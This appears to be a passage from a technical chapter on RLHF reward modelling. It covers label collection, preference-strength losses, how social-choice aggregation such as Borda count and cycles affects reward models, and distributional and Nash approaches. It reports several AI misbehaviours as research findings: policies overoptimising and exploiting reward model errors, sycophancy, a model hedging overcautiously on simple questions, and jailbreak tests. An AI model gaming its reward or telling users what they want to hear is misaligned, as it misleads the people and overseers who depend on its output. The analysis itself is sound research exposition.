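Stiennon and colleagues say that the policy "overfits". Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimisation, because an overoptimised policy does get better at raising the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues later measured this curve in detail, using a second model in place of the labellers.

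### ROUGE as the target

A hand-written measure such as ROUGE can be overoptimised in the same way. The team compared ROUGE with three of their reward models by using each for best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3B supervised model. Labellers then judged the summaries that each measure scored highest.

When summaries were selected by ROUGE, quality peaked after fewer samples and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, then declined faster. The policies trained with feedback had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, even though labellers preferred their summaries.

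This supports using learned scores rather than word counts, but only for mild optimisation. By the formula given earlier, choosing the best of 2,048 summaries corresponds to about 6.6 nats, a small fraction of the distance at which the reward model's scores had become misleading. Nats are also an imperfect measure for comparing best-of-n with PPO. At the same average reward, the two methods produced summaries of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model.

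### Gains and costs of the batch design

Collecting labels in batches gave the researchers time to check them before use, and they could repair or improve the reward model without running the whole system. They could also train many policies against the same fixed reward model. The overoptimisation test depended on this, because a reward model that changed during training would have made the effect of the KL penalty harder to isolate.

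The main drawback was that errors in the reward model went uncorrected for longer. In 2020 the model stayed fixed for a full run of 1 million episodes, compared with about 100,000 at a time in the 2019 online runs. Until the run ended, only the KL penalty limited how far the policy could exploit these errors.

The next batch could then correct the error. The team added roughly 18,000 comparisons for the fourth reward model, and about 12,000 of them included a summary from a policy trained with PPO against the third. Those policies had moved between 4 and 19 nats, so the final 1.3B policy, at 18, was within the range for which labellers had compared summaries. That is some reassurance but no guarantee, because two policies can move equally far and write quite different summaries.

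Labellers' standards can also drift when batches are spread over a long project. To detect this, the team included comparisons between a supervised model's summary and a reference summary in most batches. The share of labellers choosing the reference stayed about constant.

The two projects cannot show whether collecting labels in batches alone gave better summaries than collecting them online, because the models, the labellers' training and the policy's starting point also changed. The starting point alone could make a large difference. In 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned on reference summaries, whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts fell from 71% to 6%. Those runs still used online labels, and the labellers preferred the model that copied more.

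## What labellers recorded for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

Labellers can check a summary against its source text. A chat assistant receives requests of every kind, from story ideas to questions about code, and labellers usually have no source text they can use to settle which answer is better. Two projects published in early 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT and an assistant built at Anthropic, set the pattern for collecting comparisons on such requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the Anthropic assistant. In both projects, labellers recorded more about each judgement than the reward model received.

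### InstructGPT: ranking other people's requests

OpenAI hired its labellers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants because customers' prompts could touch on sensitive subjects. Applicants flagged sensitive texts and ranked model outputs, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on both tasks. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. Nineteen labellers later answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

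Labellers had written instructions to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. For the training data, labellers put helpfulness first, and the reward model learned that priority. When they judged the finished policy, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the team says it really cared about. The paper says that perhaps the greatest limitation of the resulting models is that in most cases they follow an instruction even if that could cause harm. The team had postponed deciding how to handle refusals, partly because a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too.

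The instructions also changed during the project. Labellers at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required them to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violence or denigrated a protected class.

On the labelling screen, the labeller first gave each output an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions like these about it. The labeller then ranked all the outputs for the prompt, and could tie two of similar quality.

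The reward model's loss used only the order of the outputs. It averaged over all the comparisons in a ranking, so with nine outputs each of the 36 comparisons had a weight of 1/36. The best output's win over the worst counted as much as its win over the runner-up, even if the labeller had given the best a 7, the runner-up a 6 and the worst a 1. The team used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of all sizes. A reward model with 175 billion might have predicted labellers' choices better, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it would have needed much more compute.

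To test whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular labellers, the team divided them into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned standards the labellers shared. However, all five groups had passed the same screening, which favoured people who agreed with the researchers. The team also hired some labellers without screening them. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labellers, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. They came from the same vendors, so their choices are weak evidence about the wider public.

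### Anthropic: choosing within a conversation

At Anthropic, labellers held conversations with the model. A labeller wrote a message and picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

The person who judged the answers was therefore the person who had asked the question. For about 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, labellers had to infer what a customer wanted. Letting people judge answers to their own questions may, however, encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, about whether someone else should do the judging to avoid this.

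Most of Anthropic's labellers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. At the start, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose labellers who wrote well and held varied conversations, on the theory that they would also judge well. They let labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told labellers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and labellers often preferred responses with broken web links.

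Anthropic's researchers agreed with these labellers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The comparable figure in OpenAI's summarisation project was 77%. The Anthropic team suspects that its sample of about 320 comparisons was unusually hard, because the reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

Labellers also marked how strongly they preferred the chosen response. According to Lambert, the scale had eight points, four on each side, with no option for a tie. The team discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference on either side. It recorded the rest only as "left" or "right" and gave them equal weight.

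Anthropic's team collected data on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, labellers asked for assistance with any task they liked and chose the more helpful response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, which the team then treated as the less preferred one. A reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a harmful request is also the most harmful. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in larger models. But the harmlessness conversations got worse with every turn because they continued from the more harmful response. The team believes this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommends having labellers choose the better response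 instead.

Collection went through three stages, in which increasingly optimised models wrote the responses:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |

In the last stage, which took about five weeks, the team updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and gave the new policy to the labellers. The team did this only for helpfulness. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons came from the starting model, so the reward model had almost no labels for harmful responses that a trained policy might produce.

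### What the label leaves out

The loss function receives each judgement as a prompt, a winning response and a losing one, without details such as the labeller's reasons. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one does not know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. The comparison records only that a cautious answer won, though the labeller may have preferred it because the question was uncertain.

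The InstructGPT team also dropped ties from training, although it had encouraged labellers to use them. This discards useful information. If a labeller ranks a short answer level with one twice as long, the extra length was worth nothing to that labeller, but without the tie the reward model can score the longer answer higher without penalty. Christiano and colleagues had kept ties in training, counting each as an even split.

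The loss also doesn't account for which labeller made each choice. InstructGPT's instructions told labellers not to assume that "football" meant American football. On a question about the rules of football, a labeller in Manila and one in Texas might still choose different answers, and the data would not show who chose which. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, its members' preferences should perhaps count for more. To do this, a developer would have to store each labeller's identity with their choices.

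A comparison also doesn't record what both answers left out. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. If a labeller had compared two such answers during training, they could have preferred the more modest one, but could not have recorded that a good answer would point out the false premise. Similarly, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released language models, says that both responses were unsafe in 35% of the comparisons where labellers also noted safety. From those comparisons, the reward model learned to score one unsafe response above another.

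### A slight preference and an overwhelming one

Strength of preference is lost even when the labeller has marked it on the screen. Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller an adult can safely take in a day, and a labeller sees two pairs of answers:

- In the first pair, both answers give the right dose. One contains a spelling mistake, and the labeller slightly prefers the other.
- In the second pair, one answer gives the right dose and the other gives ten times as much. The labeller's preference is overwhelming.

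Anthropic's procedure gives a slight preference and a stronger one the same label, as long as the slight preference is above the weakest mark. If the reward model starts with equal scores for the two answers in each pair, the loss is 0.693 for both pairs, and training pushes the scores apart equally hard.

Many comparisons can recover some of the missing information about preference strength, because people tend to agree more about large differences. If labellers split 60 to 40 over small differences in wording and 99 to 1 over dangerous errors, the fitted scores will differ by about 0.4 and 4.6 points.

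But agreement among labellers doesn't show how strongly they prefer an answer. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling, if only slightly. If 99 out of 100 labellers choose the answer without the spelling mistake, the fitted gap is again 4.6 points, and the policy gains as much by correcting the spelling as by correcting the dose. A more accurate reward model would not fix this. Bai and colleagues checked whether the gaps in their reward model's scores matched the frequency of labellers' choices, and found a very close match for a model trained only on helpfulness. This check measures how often people prefer an answer, so a reward model could pass it perfectly and still give the two errors the same penalty.

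Stronger preferences are, on average, easier to predict. Meta's labellers marked each preference on a four-level scale. The reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of choices marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". The last figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, which lends some support to Anthropic's decision to discard the weakest preferences.

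### Putting strength into the loss

Meta used these marks in training by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

−log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser − m))) )

The stronger the preference, the larger the margin, so the winner has to lead by more before the loss becomes small. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed another method, a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by m. One choice marked "much better", with m = 3, then has the same effect as three choices marked "slightly better". With the values of m from their project and a winner that leads by one point, the three losses are:

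| Labeller's mark | Plain loss | Loss with margin | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (m = 1) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Better (m = 2) | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| Much better (m = 3) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |

Both methods change what a score means. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 labellers chose A and the fitted gap was one point. If every choice carried a margin of 1, the best-fitting gap would be about 1.6, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to 84% preferring A. With the scaled loss, B could score higher than A if the 73 labellers who chose A preferred it slightly and the other 27 found B much better, because the total weights would be 73 for A and 81 for B.

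The measured gains from the margin are small. *Llama 2* reports that it improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, mainly on pairs with clearly different responses. Meta removed the margin a year later because the improvement shrank as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the three losses on the same set of about 7,000 pairs. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in which a model must give the better of two answers the higher score. The models trained with the plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When the models were first trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores rose to 92.7% for the plain loss, 93.0% for the margin loss and 93.7% for the scaled loss.

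A gain of about one point on a single benchmark is modest, and NVIDIA's researchers concluded in 2025 that this benchmark, RewardBench, was flawed and nearly saturated. The gain also hardly carried over to policies when the team trained them directly on the comparisons, using a version of each loss and no separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with a language model as judge, the scaled version scored 52.9 and the plain one 52.8, with margins of error of about three points. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a report on another series of open reward models, found that the plain Bradley–Terry loss consistently beat the alternatives tested. Strength marks may help most when comparisons are scarce, which would fit Meta's experience, but no experiment described here tested this by varying the amount of data.

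### Recording reasons and corrections

The HelpSteer2 annotators also wrote down why they preferred a response. Wang and colleagues used these reasons to train a model that reads both responses, writes a justification and then names the better one. It reached 88.1% on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better response reached 90.0%. The team suggests that the model can work out why a response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. The dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed form, so the result may not hold for more structured explanations.

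Between three and five people judged each pair of responses, and the high final agreement is partly a result of removing disagreement. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the raw judgements scored 0.49. The team kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and removed pairs where even these were far apart, which raised the score to 0.84. They then removed the 22% of samples whose average judgement rounded to zero, such as those where two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. This raised the score to 0.88.

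*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor, collected about 40,000 pairs covering science, programming and 13 languages besides English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and programming annotators needed work experience. Two reward models, trained on different parts of the data, achieved the best scores on two harder tests, 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The same starting model trained on the HelpSteer2 comparisons scored 77.3% and 68.6%. A reward model trained on all the new data scored only slightly higher than that, at 78.5% and 68.9%. None of these figures isolates the effect of recording strength or reasons, because the prompts, responses and annotators changed too.

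Strength marks in the new data may also differ in meaning between vendors. Scale AI supplied the annotators for English and programming, and their average judgements clustered around "better". Annotators from Translated, which covered the other languages, mostly gave judgements near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses therefore more alike. If the vendors are the cause, "better" from Scale AI means about as much as "slightly better" from Translated, and a loss that multiplies by strength gives Scale AI's annotators more influence.

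Annotators of the programming data had to consider coding style and helpful comments as well as correctness, but the labels did not record the reasons for their choices. A reward model trained only on those choices picked the correct program in just 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding tasks, where only correctness counts. The researchers think the annotators' attention to style may explain the low score.

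*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's annotators edited the chosen response for some prompts, which let them record improvements that neither answer contained. The reward model learned to rank the edited version above the original chosen response, and that response above the rejected one. In the socks example, the annotator could have added that there is no reason to eat them. Editing takes more work per comparison and requires annotators who can write a better answer as well as recognise one.

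### Collecting comparisons in 2026

Most public information about current practice comes from Lambert, who describes it from experience. A developer usually buys comparisons from a specialised vendor for hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Vendors have a limited supply of annotators and tend to favour large or well-known customers. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. Developers have to book work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and programming weeks in advance.

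A fairly small contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer uses the first batches to calibrate the instructions and can expect to throw out a larger share of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. If the buyer's training system isn't ready by then, deliveries continue anyway, and annotators compare outputs from a model the buyer has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons they never use in a final model.

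The schedule is tight because developers want comparisons of outputs from the current model or a closely related one. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, it gathered new comparisons on the latest model to keep the reward model accurate. Lambert considers fresh outputs particularly important but says the need for them is poorly documented.

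HelpSteer3 offers some evidence that older outputs from other models can also be useful. Its responses came from 17 models, none from the Llama family, yet NVIDIA's researchers used a reward model trained on its English part to raise Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 87.0. The judge was again a language model, so people may rate the gain differently.

Companies also collect judgements from ordinary users, by showing them two answers to compare or offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on these judgements, while others use them only to evaluate their models.

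Developers publish very little of this work. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human comparisons and explained how they collected them. He names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases. Standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data they buy. It is also unknown how much the leading developers now rely on judgements by AI models instead of people, and many newcomers skip human comparisons altogether. As an example of written instructions for annotators, Lambert cites the ones OpenAI released for InstructGPT in 2022.

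## What one score recovers when labellers disagree

Labellers who want different things can choose differently between the same two answers. When developers fit a single score to the pooled choices, they combine conflicting preferences into one ranking.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a labeller's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as who the labeller is, which aim they had in mind or whether their attention slipped. The paper shows that, under idealised conditions, fitting Bradley–Terry scores to choices affected by hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. Here an output's Borda count is the share of labellers who prefer it to another output, averaged over the alternatives.

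### A majority winner in second place

Suppose that 55% of labellers rank output A first, B second and C last, and that the other 45% rank B first, C second and A last. Every labeller is consistent and makes no mistakes. With A's score set to zero, the best-fitting scores are:

| Output | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
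| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A would win a majority vote against either B or C, but B gets the highest score because every labeller prefers it to C, which raises its average.

The reason is that the loss balances wins against losses. Raising A's score lowers the loss on every comparison that A won and raises it on every comparison that A lost. At the best fit, these effects cancel for a small change in the score, so the scores predict exactly as many wins for A as it had. The same holds for B and C. In the example, the fitted scores predict that 37% of labellers prefer A to B and 73% prefer A to C. The true figure is 55% in both cases, so each prediction is wrong, but their average is correct. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, the scores must be in the same order as the true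 average win rates.

The theorem assumes a finite set of outputs, unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and freedom to give each output any score. It also assumes either that a finite best fit exists or that the loss includes a small penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, the score of an output that won every comparison would grow without limit.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The survey applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, to the training of language models.

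Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions. One network scores the outputs for every prompt, so it can't adjust each score separately, and its scores can lose even the guarantees of Borda count. If every labeller prefers one output to another, the preferred output always has the higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the preferred output can still get the lower score when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. The same weights apply to every comparison, so the best overall fit may misrank a unanimous pair in order to fit other pairs better. The proof shows that such cases exist but not how often they occur.

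### The outputs that labellers happen to see

If the researchers remove C from the data, the labellers' opinions of A and B stay the same, but only the comparison between A and B remains. A wins it by 55 to 45, so A's fitted score is 0.2 points higher than B's.

The order of A and B can change even if C only becomes rarer. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any distribution of outputs, averaging the win rate over the outputs used in the comparisons. In the example, B comes first if C makes up more than 10% of the outputs drawn, and A comes first if C makes up less. An improving policy might gradually stop producing answers like C, and fresh comparisons could then put A ahead of B.

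Language models make this problem worse because they often produce the same answer in many wordings. If C appears in five paraphrases, it counts as five opponents, each of which B beats unanimously. Near-copies like these are harder to merge before training than exact copies. One proposed correction weights each output according to how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so outputs in crowded regions count for less. The fitted scores then depend on how one chooses to measure the distance between two answers.

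Cleaning the data can also change the winner. Developers often replace several labellers' choices on a pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. Fitting scores to true majority choices ranks outputs by how many pairwise majority votes they win. This is called the Copeland rule, and it would put A first. But a vote among three labellers only approximates the true majority. Using three-labeller votes would raise A's win rate against B from 55% to about 57%, and B would still have the highest average.

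Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. Labellers who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. If a little over 35 of every 100 labellers did this, B's average win rate would fall below A's 55%, and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this a vulnerability of RLHF, though labellers could exploit it reliably only if they knew roughly what the others prefer.

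### Cycles

Now suppose that the labellers fall into three equal groups:

- The first group ranks A over B over C.
- The second ranks B over C over A.
- The third ranks C over A over B.

If two-thirds of labellers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, then every output has an average win rate of 50% and the fitted scores are equal. The reward model predicts an even split on each pair, although a model that looked at both outputs together could predict the labeller's choice two times out of three. The rewards don't push the policy towards any of the three outputs, just as if every labeller were indifferent.

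More data would not help, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give an exact condition under which one score per output can reproduce all the preference shares. For any three outputs, it requires the odds to multiply, which is simple to check. If people prefer A to B and B to C by 2 to 1 each, they must prefer A to C by 4 to 1. In the cycle, they prefer C to A by 2 to 1 instead.

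The condition can also fail without a cycle. In the example with 55% and 45%, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so the ranking is consistent. But the odds are 1.2 to 1 for A over B, infinite for B over C, and only 1.2 to 1 for A over C.

When the condition fails, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest overall to the true shares. The distance is measured by KL divergence, averaged over the pairs with more weight on those that labellers compared more often. The choice of pairs therefore affects what the reward model learns, as it did when C dropped out of the data. Pukdee and colleagues also show that developers can guarantee the condition by generating the winning and losing outputs independently, for example with a good and a bad generator. But such data reflect how the developers set up the two generators more than what people prefer.

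### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Developers may want a score that reflects how much an output benefits people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons recover the right order if disagreement is just noise that is independent across outputs and has the same distribution for each, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual.

Fitted scores can rank answers in the wrong order when the stakes differ between people. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to university, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US financial aid for low-income students. Suppose that including this information makes the answer 1 point less useful to each of the 80% who don't need it, and 50 points more useful to each of the other 20%. Including it raises usefulness by an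 average of 9.2 points per user. But users vote 80 to 20 against it, so the answer without it gets a fitted score 1.4 points higher.

When labellers disagree, no method of processing their comparisons can always identify which output is better on average. Suppose half the labellers value output B 3 points more than A, and the other half value it 1 point less. B is then 1 point better on average. If half instead value B 1 point more and the rest value it 3 points less, B is 1 point worse on average. Labellers split evenly in both cases, so any method that uses only their choices must rank A and B the same way in both, and will be wrong in at least one. Each comparison leaves out how strongly the labeller prefers one output, and pooling the comparisons also removes the record of who prefers which.

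Pooled comparisons can't show whether an output is a compromise. Suppose one labeller ranks B over A over C and another ranks C over A over B, so A is second choice for both. If they instead ranked A over B over C and C over B over A, one would like A best and the other would like it least. Each pair of outputs splits evenly in both situations, so the pooled data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a case like this to prove that, among voting rules that award points for each position in a ranking, Borda count is essentially the only one that can be calculated from pairwise shares alone.

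Collecting slightly more data from each labeller can help a lot. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per labeller is not enough to tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per labeller are enough to identify the different types of labeller in some mathematical models, given assumptions about how preferences relate to the features of the outputs. The time a labeller takes to decide may also carry some information about how strong their preference is.

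Rankings like those collected for InstructGPT already contain this kind of information. Full rankings of A, B and C would reveal the two camps in the example, but the loss splits each ranking into separate comparisons.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each output. In one version, it gives each output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers A to B is

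P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If people disagree strongly about an output, it will win some comparisons against much better outputs and lose some against much worse ones. A large σ fits that pattern because it pulls all the output's predicted win rates towards 50%. The other version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

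The team tested the method on text using Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. These contained little hidden context, because most harmlessness prompts included provocations that the reward models could use to distinguish the two aims. To create a conflict, the team had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim. When GPT-3.5 labelled by the same aim as the original labellers, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

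The distributional models detected the mixture without any information about it. The team measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between outputs, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixed data. For the version with ten scores, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

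The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They collected 187 pairs of responses from ChatGPT and Claude in which one was safe and the other harmful. They counted how often each reward model gave the harmful one a higher score. They also checked how well the reward models predicted labellers' choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

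| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, using the 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
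| Ten scores, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models made fewer errors because the researchers compared responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores, a value near the bottom of the range. When they compared responses by mean score, both models did slightly worse than the single-score model. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean score than the refusal because it was more helpful. But its predicted scores were also more spread out, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, so its 1st percentile was lower.

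This evidence is fairly limited. The largest improvement, from 25.1% to 13.4%, is a difference of 22 of the 187 pairs, and the researchers had created the conflict deliberately. They didn't train a policy against these scores, so the test doesn't show whether the advantage would survive optimisation. Scoring by the 1st percentile also penalises any output that people disagree about, including a joke that some find funny and others find dull. The method can detect disagreement, but a developer still has to decide when a disputed output deserves a lower score.

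### The case for Borda count

Any system that gives everyone the same answer has to combine people's preferences, and Borda count is a reasonable way to do it. In the example, 45% of labellers rank B first and nobody ranks it last, while a small majority ranks A first and everyone else ranks it last. A developer who wants to avoid answers that many users dislike could well choose B. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the narrow support of a majority.

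Average benefit isn't clearly a better goal. It would have protected the low-income students, but it gives great influence to anyone with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues say this could be quite dangerous.

Critics reply that Borda count can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Its dependence on the sampled outputs is harder to defend, because a different sample can change which answer wins even when nobody's preferences change. Developers who never deliberately chose Borda count may not notice this.

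### Separate scores for groups and individuals

Developers can fit several reward models instead of one. They usually group labellers by demographic data or by the pattern of their choices, then fit one model to each group. The 55% and the 45% would each get a reward model that describes them correctly. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, point out that some methods of this kind require training several models and keeping them in memory. They propose a single model that identifies a user's preferences during the interaction.

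Halpern and colleagues also describe a way to avoid defining the groups in advance. Researchers fit a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the observed preference shares. Three equally weighted models, one for each group of labellers, would reproduce the cycle exactly. But the shares alone do not always determine the groups, because different sets of rankings can produce the same shares, as the example with two labellers showed.

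Someone must also decide how to use the models. A system could show several answers, let users choose a model, or pick one at random for each response. Random choice preserves variety, but some users will get an answer tailored to people they disagree with. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective. It looks for policies where no change would help one group without hurting another. This rules out C, because everyone prefers B to C, but it doesn't settle the choice between A and B.

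A developer can go further and model each user individually. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes reward models that infer a hidden variable for each user and adjust the scores accordingly. Few users provide enough comparisons to train their own model, so methods like this share most of the model across users and estimate only a small part for each one. The survey warns that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and it mentions calls to limit it.

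Individual models also don't resolve every disagreement. A user who asks how to rob a bank may well prefer an answer that explains how. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is partly about what an assistant should do when a user's wishes could hurt other people, and a more accurate model of that user doesn't answer that question.

### Optimising win rates directly

In Nash learning from human feedback, developers replace the score for each output with a preference model, which takes two outputs and predicts what share of people would prefer one to the other. They then look for a policy whose outputs are preferred to those of any other policy at least half the time, on average. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, meaning that neither can do better by changing on its own.

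If we ignore the KL penalty, the policy always produces A in the example with the 55% and 45% camps, because A beats each alternative. Removing C makes no difference. In the cycle, the policy produces each output a third of the time, which reflects the disagreement among labellers. Near-copies of an output can still affect the result, but exact copies do not.

Nash learning also has better worst-case guarantees. The analysis reported by Halpern and colleagues assumes that each labeller values outputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and makes some random errors. The chance of choosing one output over another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by η (eta), so a larger η means that labellers more reliably choose the output they value more. The analysis divides the highest average value any policy could achieve by the average value the method achieves. When η is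 large, this ratio can reach about η/2 for Nash learning, and no method that gets one anonymous comparison per labeller can guarantee a lower ratio. For a policy that always produces the output with the highest Borda count, the worst-case ratio is at least about twice as high. These figures are for the least favourable set of preferences and give little information about typical ones.

The method requires more computation. A reward model can compare 16 outputs for one prompt using 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 predictions. In practice, developers approximate the equilibrium by training the policy to produce outputs that are preferred over those from its own earlier versions.

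Its choice of A over B is also debatable, since 45% of labellers like A least. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object that the method optimises only average win rates. An answer that half of people love and half hate can have the same average as one that everyone finds acceptable, and a model with a good average can still occasionally give terrible answers. They propose giving more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety results without a significant drop in the average win rate. The version they study in most detail guards against losing badly to particular outputs. Protecting particular groups of labellers requires a more general version, and the developer has to specify the groups.

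Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent. Their alternative starts with an output from the reference model and repeatedly replaces it with a new one, favouring outputs that people prefer to the current one. In the cycle, this process would keep moving between A, B and C.

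They also show that if each preference depends only on the difference between two scores, their method and Nash learning both give the same policy as ordinary RLHF. If preferences depart only slightly from this pattern, the first step of their procedure closely matches RLHF where the reward is how strongly a response is preferred, on average, to the reference model's outputs. The second step adds most of the correction for cycles and similar inconsistencies, and further steps change little.

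## What open reward models learn to score

Despite these alternatives, many research groups still fit reward models that give each output a single score, and some publish them. Anyone can download a published model and test what raises its score before training a policy against it.

### How much of the reward is length

In OpenAI's 2020 project, longer summaries explained part of the policies' lead. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined the effect of length more closely. They used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons, each with its own reward model:

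- WebGPT contains 19,600 human judgements of long answers to general questions.
- Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the winner.
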